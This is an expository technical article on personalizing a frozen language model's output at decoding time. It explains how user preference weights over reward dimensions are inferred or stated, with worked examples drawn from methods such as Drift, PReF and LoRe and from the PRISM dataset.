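# Personalized alignment at decoding time: inferring a user's preference weights to guide a frozen language model

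## Reward dimensions, user weights and a frozen model

Personalized alignment at decoding time is a family of methods for fitting a language model's answers to one person without retraining the model. A language model writes text piece by piece, and its parameters (billions of numbers set during training) determine how probable each next piece is. These methods use a *frozen model*, whose parameters stay fixed, and change only *decoding*, the step-by-step choice of the next piece. They score possible continuations on several qualities, such as conciseness or formality, and multiply each score by a weight that reflects how much the user cares about that quality. They then add up the weighted scores and make continuations with higher totals more likely to be chosen.

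Suppose a school pupil and an immunologist both ask how a vaccine works. The pupil wants four plain sentences, while the immunologist wants the mechanism, with the proper names of the cells. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) motivates the field with a similar pair, an expert and a beginner who ask the same question. The usual way of adapting a model to human taste, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't account for this difference. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a single reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards whatever that reward model scores highly, for all users. If half the annotators want short answers and half want long ones, their choices cancel and the reward barely depends on length, so training doesn't push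 the model towards a short answer for the pupil or a long one for the immunologist.

### Text, tokens and where a reward attaches

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The decoding procedure picks one, appends it, and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the response. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a method for steering a frozen model with a single personalized reward model, treats this as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is $s_t$ with $a_t$ appended.

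Classical RLHF scores only finished responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the learned reward therefore arrives at the last token, while earlier tokens receive only a penalty for drifting from the original model. This is enough to rank complete responses, but it doesn't help much in choosing the next token, because the reward model never learned to score partial responses. A *token-level reward* scores each candidate next token given the text so far, and the reward of the whole response is the sum over its tokens.

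### From choices to a reward

Nearly all of this work starts from the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the chance that a person picks $y_1$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The formula allows for people sometimes picking the response they like less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls it a useful approximation that often works well. The book describes the standard way to fit it, which is to replace a language model's output with a small layer that produces a single number and train that number to predict the recorded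 choices.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change its predictions, so comparisons cannot show how satisfied a user is in absolute terms.

Pooling users' comparisons can hide a minority's much stronger preference. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to B by 2 units, and the other 40% prefer B by 6. On average, B is ahead by 1.2 units. But the Bradley-Terry formula turns both gaps into near-certain choices (88% and 99.8%), so A wins about 53% of the pooled comparisons, and a single fitted reward puts A slightly ahead. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves in general that fitting one reward to people who differ in ways the data do not record amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment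 with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), even infinitely many comparisons lead a single Bradley-Terry reward to the Borda ranking, which need not agree with the ranking by average utility.

And a perfect average would still be an average. The alternative is to give each user $u$ a separate reward $r_u$. Fitting a whole reward model to one person takes far more comparisons than anyone will sit through, so the methods assume that people differ in a restricted way:

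$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a *reward dimension*, a score for one quality of a response, and $\phi$ is the same for all users. The vector $w_u$ holds the user's *preference weights*. A large weight means that the quality matters a lot to this person, and a negative one means that the person wants less of it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) builds its method, PReF, on this sum, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same linear form inside a Bradley-Terry model for each person. Because users share $\phi$, fitting a new user with six dimensions requires estimating only six numbers.

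The table below scores three invented answers to the vaccine question on conciseness and technical depth. The pupil's weights are (1, 0.2), the immunologist's are (0.2, 1), and the last column uses their mean, (0.6, 0.6).

| Answer | Conciseness | Depth | Pupil's reward | Immunologist's reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
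| C | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 3.12 |

Between A and B, the pupil picks A about 80% of the time and the immunologist picks it about 7% of the time. The answers and their scores are the same for both people, so the difference comes entirely from their weights. The averaged reward ranks C highest, although C is neither person's first choice.

However, the sum cannot express a preference such as "formal, but only when the answer is long" unless some dimension already captures that combination. It also holds $w_u$ fixed across prompts, although Xie and colleagues remark that the same person may want different things on different occasions.

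### How a reward changes a frozen model's probabilities

Picking the highest-scoring text outright would be a mistake. A reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it was trained on, and an unchecked search will find odd strings with high scores. RLHF therefore maximizes reward minus a charge for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

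Here $\pi$ is the model we are solving for. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, which is short. Define

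$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$.

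The ideal personalized model's probability for an answer is therefore proportional to the frozen model's probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$. The formula requires no training. Suppose the frozen model gives only three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 50%, 20% and 30%. With $\beta=1$, the immunologist's reward raises B from 20% to 56%, while the pupil's reward lowers it to 6%. With $\beta=4$, the immunologist's reward raises B to only 29%. The factor $1/\beta$ is the *guidance strength*. Since reward enters only as $r/\beta$, doubling every preference weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A method that estimates the direction of a user's weights but not their size must therefore set the strength some other way.

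Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, put the weighted sum into this solution. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

$$\pi_u(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_{j=1}^{k}\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_{u,j}}{\beta}\,\phi_j(x,y)\Big).$$

Every dimension contributes its own factor, and a new user changes only the exponents.

The solution also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

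$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. This leaves the *log-ratio reward*, which measures how much more probable one model makes a text than another does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used it to train a model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It is useful for personalization because any pair of models, or one model under two different prompts, defines a reward that can score text. But a reward intended to measure conciseness, for example, may instead measure something that tends to accompany it, so what it measures has to be tested empirically.

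The log-ratio has a further convenience. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, and each term can serve as a token-level reward. In *From r to Q* the derivation goes on to show what a term measures when $\pi^*$ is optimal:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

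where $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state, roughly the reward still obtainable from that point after the KL charge. A token can therefore score well without earning anything itself, because it opens the way to a good continuation. "In short," adds nothing to an answer's conciseness, but what tends to follow it does. A score that counted only immediate reward would miss this.

### The pipeline

The methods differ in almost every component but share an order of work.

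1. **Obtain the dimensions.** Someone has to supply $\phi$. Developers can name the qualities in advance and find a scorer for each, as in Drift, or learn the dimensions from many people's comparisons, as in PReF.
2. **Obtain the weights.** The user states them, or the system infers them from a few choices between pairs of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues put the number of questions they need at 10 to 20.
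3. **Score the candidates.** The candidates may be whole responses or possible next tokens. The system computes $w_u\cdot\phi$ for each.
4. **Choose.** With whole responses, the system can generate N of them and keep the best, which is *best-of-N*. With tokens, it adds the weighted reward to the frozen model's log-probabilities and draws the next token from the result, over and over. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) has a version of each, and its token-by-token variant steps in only when the frozen model's next-token distribution is spread out beyond a set threshold.

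The first step happens once for all users, and the second happens once per user, with updates if the user keeps giving feedback. The last two steps run for every response.

One alternative is to fine-tune a model for each user. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that this typically takes thousands of data points per person, and the operator must then store and maintain every version. Lighter variants, described in *CARD* (2026), keep one shared model and train a small add-on for each person. *EXACT* (2026) notes that most personalization methods still adapt the model in training, whereas decoding-time methods suit cases where only a handful of a user's choices are available. Another approach trains one model per dimension and merges their parameters or predictions in proportion to the user's weights. This avoids a training run for each user, but every added dimension requires training another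 model. Decoding-time steering instead applies the user's preferences during generation. Xie and colleagues point out that it depends on reward models that are trained beforehand and hard to inspect, and that scoring during generation adds computation, which is a problem where speed matters. Decoding-time steering is probably still a good choice for an operator with very many users and little data on each, but it may not be for one with a few heavy users.

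### PRISM, a record of identified people's choices

Testing any of this on real preferences requires data that link each choice to the person who made it, and most preference datasets omit that link. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) provide the main exception in this literature, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model. Then they wrote their own prompts, some on any subject, some on their values and some on controversies. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The top-rated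 model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn.

The data support the concern about using a single reward. In the US sample, no model was the favourite in more than 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared. Differences in topic could explain some of this variation, but Kirk and colleagues found that ratings also differed when people entered near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. The survey suggests that personal weights matter most where participants disagree. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with means between 86 and 89 out of 100, but differed on whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings spread around a mean of 54.

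PRISM covers many people but has little data on each. Kim and colleagues count 19.5 examples per user on average, and their experiments used only six participants, each with more than 50 annotated pairs. Because participants wrote their own prompts, there is almost no overlap in what they judged, and PReF needs overlap to learn shared dimensions. To create this overlap, Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the users, which brought the data to 50 preferences per prompt. Of two results "on PRISM", one may therefore be based on the choices of six people and the other on largely synthetic judgments. Kirk and colleagues also instructed the models to keep their answers within 50 words, so the ratings contain little information about how much length or detail a person wants.

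## Where the reward dimensions come from

An operator has to choose the reward dimensions before learning anything about a particular user, and that choice limits which preferences can be inferred later. For example, comparisons can't reveal that someone likes jokes if none of the dimensions responds to humour. Developers can name a quality and either train a scorer for it or measure it with a prompt, or they can extract dimensions from many people's choices without naming them first.

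### A trained reward model for each named quality

Suppose developers want to score responses for being helpful, harmless and humorous. For each quality, they collect judgments about that quality alone, such as which of two answers is funnier. They then train a separate reward model on those judgments, much as RLHF trains one on overall preference. Each model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The annotators don't have to share the future user's taste, because someone who dislikes jokes can still say which answer is funnier.

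The drawback is that each quality needs its own data and training, which keeps the list short. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training such scorers, covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Kim and colleagues fitted user weights to these five dimensions and to their own prompted attributes, and found that the HelpSteer2 dimensions predicted people's choices less well. They attribute this to the narrow range of the five dimensions. That seems right, because only complexity and verbosity look like matters of taste. Nearly everyone wants a correct and coherent answer, and a dimension that all users weight alike can't be used to distinguish between them.

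Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *LoRe* that dimensions developers select in advance, such as personality traits or writing styles, sort people into types and may miss the variation within a type. People may also have preferences that are hard to put into words, which a predefined list would leave out.

### Attributes measured by a prompt

Drift keeps the names but needs no training data for them. It takes a small language model and computes how probable a given response is under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). The base prompt $s_0$ is "You are an AI assistant." The attribute prompt $s_j$ adds a cue, as in "You are an emotional AI assistant." The reward for attribute $j$ is the difference in log-probability:

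$$\phi_j(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x,s_j) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x,s_0).$$

This reward is the log-ratio of the probabilities one model assigns to a text under two prompts. In an invented example with a cue for conciseness, a two-sentence answer has log-probability −40 under the base prompt and −36 with the cue, so it scores 4. A five-paragraph answer goes from −310 to −322, so it scores −12. At this stage, the small model only computes probabilities for existing text. Kim and colleagues used scoring models of one and two billion parameters alongside frozen models of eight and nine billion.

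Adding an attribute takes only one sentence, so the pool can be large. Kim and colleagues use 41. Some describe tone (formal, humorous, fond of exclamations), some describe expertise (engineering, sociology), and others describe outlook (utilitarian, pessimistic, collectivist). The pool also includes sycophancy and a liking for conspiracy theories. Kim and colleagues point out that an operator can see which attributes a user activates and block a harmful one before it affects any output.

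Drift estimates a weight for all 41 attributes from the user's choices, then keeps the seven with the largest absolute weights for decoding, so a strong dislike counts as much as a strong liking. Using fewer attributes saves computation because each one requires another pass of the small model for every generated token. In tests with 40 examples per user, going from 40 attributes to 10 lowered accuracy only modestly, though slightly more for PRISM's real participants than for simulated ones. Even with five attributes, Drift did better than HelpSteer2's five. Drift picks its five for each user from a large pool, while HelpSteer2's are the same for everyone, so the advantage may come from the size of the pool rather than from better measurement. Kim and colleagues concede that an attribute could be measured more precisely with purpose-built data.

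A prompt cue may not measure the attribute it names. The formula guarantees only that the score reflects how the cue changes the small model's probabilities, and it is hard to say what a model with one billion parameters does differently when its prompt describes it as "myopic", one of the 41 attributes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse this thoroughly and that some cues may fail, but argue that unreliable attributes are unlikely to make it into decoding. That argument holds for a score that is mostly noise, which would tend to get a small weight, but a score that consistently tracks the wrong thing can predict choices very well and will then be kept under a misleading name.

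One PRISM participant used language models only for language learning. On average, the answers this person chose scored 1.46 higher than the rejected ones on the "concise" attribute, 1.19 lower on "old-fashioned" and 1.09 lower on "proverb". Kim and colleagues find this fitting for a language learner, which is a natural reading. However, PRISM capped answers at 50 words, so they could not differ much in length, and the "concise" score may reflect plain wording instead.

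Length can also distort the other scores, because each is a sum over tokens. If the cue for old-fashioned English makes every ordinary modern token slightly less probable, a long answer will score lower than a short one just because it is longer. Researchers could check the scores directly by having people rate answers for each attribute and comparing those ratings with the log-ratios. The existing evidence is indirect, since it shows that the scores together help predict which answers people pick.

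### Dimensions learned from many people's choices

PReF starts from a table of users' choices, without names for the reward dimensions. The table has a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, with a 1 where the user picked the first response and a 0 where they picked the second. The small example below is invented. Its column headings are for the reader, and the algorithm gets only the ones and zeros.

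| User | Pair 1: short or long | Pair 2: short or long | Pair 3: formal or casual | Pair 4: formal or casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs 1 and 2 split the users in the same way, and so do pairs 3 and 4. Two numbers per user are therefore enough to explain four columns. PReF looks for regularities like this in a much larger table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, user $u$ picks the first response of pair $m$ with probability

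$$P_{um} = \sigma(w_u\cdot\Delta\phi_m), \qquad \Delta\phi_m = \phi(x_m,y_m^1)-\phi(x_m,y_m^2),$$

where both the weights and the features are unknown. If the features were known, finding the weights would be ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer. Estimating both at once is harder because they multiply each other. The problem has many local optima, and a fit from a random start can get stuck in a poor one.

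Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique for writing a table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern is one score per user multiplied by one score per pair, and SVD orders the patterns by how much of the table they account for. PReF keeps the first $k$. The invented table needs exactly two. The first gives all four pairs the same score, so it amounts to "short and formal". The second gives positive scores to pairs 1 and 2 and negative scores to pairs 3 and 4, so it amounts to "short and casual". Together they reproduce the table, but neither isolates length or formality.

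These scores cover only the pairs in the table. To score new text, PReF trains a language model with half a billion parameters and $k$ outputs to reproduce the scores from the prompt and the responses.

The SVD result is only a rough start, because it treats the ones and zeros as if they were the probabilities themselves. In the example, Dia's score is zero on both patterns. Under the logistic formula that means a coin flip on every pair, yet she picked the second response all four times. In the second stage PReF adjusts the network and the user weights together by maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded choices as probable as possible:

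$$\max_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_{(u,m)}\log\sigma\big(c_{um}\,w_u\cdot\Delta\phi_m\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_u\|w_u\|^2.$$

Here $c_{um}$ is 1 if the user picked the first response and −1 otherwise, and the first sum runs over the recorded choices. The last term is L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of each user's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues added it because either the weights or the features tended to grow very large, which hurt performance. The output is the network $\phi$.

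To test the two safeguards, each version of the method was trained ten times with different random seeds. Without the SVD start, results varied much more from run to run, particularly for new users. Removing the L2 term also increased the spread. This stability matters because an operator who trains the basis once and builds everything on it can't average over ten runs. More training data and larger networks improved the predictions, though the gap between network sizes narrowed as the data grew.

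### Why several people have to judge the same pair

If each column of the table contains only one choice, the choices contain no information about which weights are right. Whatever nonzero weight vector $w_u$ each user $u$ is given, the features of each pair that user judged can be set to a large positive multiple of $w_u$ if the user picked the first response, or a large negative multiple if the user picked the second. The formula then predicts every recorded choice with near certainty. When several people judge the same pair, one set of features has to account for all their choices, so their agreements and disagreements begin to constrain the weights.

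PRISM has almost no such overlap, and Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem "ill-posed" without it. To simulate the missing judgments, they selected 2,262 controversial prompts from PRISM and kept one recorded answer to each. A language model rewrote that answer to suit a randomly drawn participant, producing the second response in the pair. GPT-4o then judged each pair on behalf of 50 participants, based on their survey profiles. This gave about 110,000 choices, or 3% of the full table. The basis therefore reflects GPT-4o's simulation of how these people differ, and how well that matches their real differences is an open question.

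LoRe avoids the need for a shared table by restricting the features. Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model, keep its parameters fixed, and read off the 4,096 numbers it computes for a response just before its final score. These numbers are an *embedding*, $e(x,y)$. LoRe learns a matrix $M$ that turns them into a few reward dimensions:

$$\phi(x,y) = M\,e(x,y).$$

Features can no longer take arbitrary values for each pair, because all pairs share the same matrix $M$. If two people judge different pairs with similar embeddings, their choices constrain the same entries of $M$. Similar texts therefore link different people's choices, as shared pairs do in PReF's table. PReF's network also links similar texts, but its SVD initialization depends on the table.

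LoRe fits $M$ and all the users' weights jointly by maximum likelihood, without SVD. The "low-rank" in its full title refers to the small number of shared dimensions, as in PReF. Unlike PReF, LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. A user who dislikes formality therefore can't have a negative weight on it, so the basis needs another dimension that gives casual answers the higher score.

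Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM's own human choices, with fewer than four training examples per person on average. It predicted 71.0% of new users' choices, against 61.0% for a single shared reward. That advantage disappeared when Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested LoRe in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). They gave each new user more than nine examples, and LoRe scored 59.7%, against 60.2% for a shared reward. This weakens the case that overlap is unnecessary, although they were promoting a rival method, used a different underlying model and built the pairs differently. The shared reward scored about the same in both tests, so a weaker underlying model does not obviously explain LoRe's drop. Their own method reached only 61.6%. These results make it doubtful that anyone has learned a very useful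 basis from PRISM's scattered choices.

In the same study, PReF did badly when few users had judged the same prompts. Lee and colleagues tested it on PersonalLLM, a dataset whose simulated users are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. When these users differed most, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones, while a shared reward achieved 90.5%. Each training user had judged 45 prompts from a set of more than 9,000, so each prompt was judged by fewer than five users on average. But new users supplied only nine comparisons each, so poor weight estimates may also have contributed.

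### How many dimensions to keep

Each added dimension can capture a finer difference between people, but it also adds a number to estimate for every new user. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of dimensions on their augmented PRISM data, with 40 comparisons per new user, and found that gains were small beyond six. In the SVD of the choice table, the strength of successive patterns also fell steeply and then levelled off at about six. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest checking where this happens before training, which could save an operator from training a separate model for every candidate number of dimensions.

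However, the bend at six dimensions came from GPT-4o's simulated choices, so it reflects how many ways GPT-4o's judgments varied from one profile to another, not how many ways people's preferences vary. Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20 dimensions with their own method on other data. Eight worked best on PersonalLLM and on a set of human judgments of Reddit summaries, and twelve worked best on PRISM's human choices. Performance declined slightly beyond those numbers.

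A larger basis may also contain near-duplicates, so the number of outputs a network has can overstate how many differences between people it captures. Lee and colleagues penalize pairs of dimensions that lie too close together during training. Without the penalty, accuracy on PersonalLLM fell from 95.3% to 91.7%.

### What a learned weight means

Learned dimensions have no names, so Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to label them. Their dataset, Attributes, used GPT-4o to simulate 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise and polite or rude. After training on the simulated users' choices, they computed the *principal components* of the response scores, which are the directions along which the scores vary most. For each component, they gave GPT-4 the responses at the two extremes and asked it to describe the difference. The labels included "Informal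 vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

Both of these were among the seven pairs behind the data. It is encouraging that the method can recover some differences that someone built into the data, but real users may not divide so neatly. When Lee and colleagues had a language model label dimensions learned from PRISM's human choices, the labels were blends that are much harder to tell apart, such as "Thorough & Genuine" and "Empathetic & Principled".

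The labels also belong to the principal components, and the network's raw outputs may point in quite different directions. This is possible because the choices do not determine the basis. Take any invertible $k\times k$ matrix $R$, multiply the features by it, and multiply the weights by the inverse of its transpose:

$$(R^{-\top}w_u)\cdot(R\,\phi) = w_u^{\top}R^{-1}R\,\phi = w_u\cdot\phi.$$

Suppose the fit to the invented table had produced length and formality as its two dimensions. One could replace them with their sum and their difference and adjust each person's weights to match. Every reward would stay the same, and so would every predicted choice. The table below gives each person's weights in both versions.

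| User | Weight on "short" | Weight on "formal" | Weight on "short and formal" | Weight on "short and casual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cem | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dia | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first version, Ben's weights are 1 and −1, so an answer that scores 2 on "short" and 0.5 on "formal" has a reward of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. In the other version, the same answer scores 2.5 and 1.5, and Ben's weights of 0 and 1 again give 1.5. Ben cares about two things in the first version and only one in the second, but his comparisons can't show which is correct because both versions give every answer the same reward.

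L2 regularization favours some values of $R$ over others, but the penalty is the same for all rotations of the basis because a rotation leaves the length of every weight vector unchanged. LoRe's rule that weights be non-negative and add up to one excludes many alternative bases, but not all. For example, if every user's weights lie between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), those two mixtures can be the new basis, and users' weights will then spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

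A weight therefore has no meaning apart from its basis. Two training runs can give the same person very different weights and make the same predictions. An operator who retrains the basis can't reuse the old weights unchanged and will probably need to estimate them again from each user's recorded choices. Showing a user "dimension 3: 0.8" makes sense only if someone has checked what dimension 3 responds to. Drift's prompts, by contrast, fix the basis in advance, so its weights are at least comparable from one month to the next, though it is still uncertain whether each prompt captures the attribute it is named for.

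### Tastes outside the basis

All three approaches fail in the same way when a user cares about something that no combination of the dimensions can express. Suppose the immunologist wants answers that cite studies, but the only dimensions are length, formality and humour. If answers with citations don't differ from the rest on these dimensions, her choices will look like noise and her weights will stay near zero. If they tend to be longer, the fit will give her a positive weight on length, and she will get longer answers, possibly without citations. More comparisons will make the estimate of that weight more precise without correcting the mistake.

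When Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on volunteers, using dimensions learned from the Attributes data, some volunteers preferred the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. One explanation the researchers offer is that the dimensions covered too few qualities to include anything the indifferent volunteers cared about. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since each person judged only 15 test pairs.

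How to add a missing dimension depends on where the existing ones came from. With Drift, a developer who suspects that citations matter can add a prompt about them and immediately rescore the user's past choices. A learned basis needs new judgments from many people on pairs in which only one answer cites studies. If the two answers in each training pair never differ in some quality, people's choices between them can't show who wants it.

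## Asking users to state their weights

Once the dimensions are fixed, the system needs the user's weight for each one. The quickest way to get these weights is to ask the user, but how useful the answers are depends on how the question is asked.

### Sliders, named traits and written instructions

Users can set a slider for each dimension, and a system can use the resulting numbers directly as $w_u$. In the PRISM survey, Kirk and colleagues used sliders to ask participants, before any conversation, how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on, and recorded each slider position as a number from 0 to 100.

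However, a rating of importance is not quite a weight. Weights can be negative, and a slider at 0 doesn't show whether someone is indifferent to a quality or wants less of it. People also call most things important. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) had to leave 33 participants out of part of their reanalysis of PRISM, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, because they had rated all seven attributes identically.

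Asking users to choose between named traits, such as "concise" and "verbose", shows which one they prefer but not how strongly. The developer has to set the size of the weight, so everyone who ticks "concise" gets the same one. But the question is easy to answer, and the answer leaves little doubt about the weight's sign.

A written description can hold much more than slider ratings. PRISM participants also wrote a set of principles for a model to follow in every task. Shenfeld and colleagues reprint the profile of one woman who put six of her eight sliders at 100, which reveals little about her priorities. In her written principles, she asked for honest feedback with no positive spin, short answers, and a plain "I don't know" when the model had nothing to offer. Text can also state conditions. Another participant wanted brief answers that expand only on request, which no fixed weight on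 length can express. But text doesn't contain weights, so either a trained model has to turn it into numbers, as in PAD, the method from Chen and colleagues, or the frozen model has to read it as part of its prompt.

Commercial assistants invite users to describe what they want through settings pages and custom instructions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployed systems typically personalize by inserting information about the user into the system prompt. A "concise" setting in such a product therefore probably changes the text that the model reads, and its label is not evidence that the setting adjusts a reward weight.

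### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose a user gives conciseness and warmth a weight of 1 each, meaning that they matter equally, but the conciseness scores vary much more than the warmth scores. The table shows four invented answers to the same prompt. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean, is 10 for conciseness and 1 for warmth.

| Answer | Conciseness | Warmth | Raw total | Conciseness, standardized | Warmth, standardized | Standardized total |
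|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 4.8 | 68.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 52 | 6.4 | 58.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| C | 48 | 3.6 | 51.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| D | 36 | 5.2 | 41.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The raw total ranks the answers by conciseness alone. Warmth accounts for about 1% of the variance in the total, so the user's second slider has almost no effect. *Standardizing* each score means subtracting its mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$. After standardizing, B overtakes A because B is the warmest answer and slightly more concise than average, and C drops to last place because it is the coldest.

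Standardizing amounts to changing the weights:

$$\sum_j w_{u,j}\,\frac{\phi_j-\mu_j}{s_j} = \sum_j \frac{w_{u,j}}{s_j}\,\phi_j - \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the example, the user's weights of (1, 1) become (0.1, 1) on the raw scores. Standardizing also shrinks the total. On raw scores A leads B by 10.4, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 33,000 at $\beta=1$. On standardized scores B leads A by 0.4, which multiplies the odds of B against A by only about 1.5. An operator who standardizes the rewards needs to retune the guidance strength.

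The standard deviation also depends on which answers are included. Length varies a great deal between a request for a date and a request for an essay, but a user only chooses among answers to one prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract each feature's average within a conversation before computing the standard deviation. The resulting unit is still specific to the data. Because of PRISM's 50-word cap, one standard deviation of length is a small number of words there. Reusing that unit for a model that writes full pages would give length far too much influence.

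Other scorers have the same problem. Drift's log-ratios depend on how strongly each cue changes the small model's probabilities, so equal weights on "formal" and "pessimistic" may have different effects. Learned dimensions have no natural unit, because people's choices don't determine the basis.

Standardizing rewards doesn't remove the correlation between them. If a user puts equal weights on conciseness, plain wording and warmth, and conciseness and plain wording have a correlation of 0.9 while warmth is unrelated to both, the total has a correlation of 0.87 with conciseness but only 0.46 with warmth. The user has in effect asked for short, plain answers twice. When two qualities are opposed, equal weights on both largely cancel. If conciseness and depth have a correlation of −0.8, their total has a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 1 for either score alone, so a user who sets both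 sliders to the maximum gets less steering than one who raises only one.

Overlap of this kind is common in people's impressions of models. When Chen and colleagues averaged PRISM participants' perceptions of each model on the seven attributes, the attribute averages had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.92 across 21 models. The attributes may overlap less in individual responses, since averaging hides differences between responses. An operator could subtract the overlap, so that the warmth slider controls only the part of warmth that the other scores don't predict, but then the label "warmth" would no longer be accurate. It is probably better to show users how a sample answer changes as they move the slider, and let them stop where they like the result.

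### Do people know what drives their choices?

Kim and colleagues infer weights from behaviour partly because, they argue, most users struggle to put complex preferences into words. They cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments and explain those judgments with theories about what ought to have mattered. The explanations are accurate when the theory happens to be right, but they are wrong when the real influence isn't obvious. For example, a user might say they preferred an answer for its accuracy when they Preferred it mostly for its length.

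The original PRISM results seem to support this. The importance that participants gave each attribute in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for picking a response. But those reasons are self-reports too, and Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations besides poor self-knowledge. For example, someone may care about safety but never have a conversation in which it comes up.

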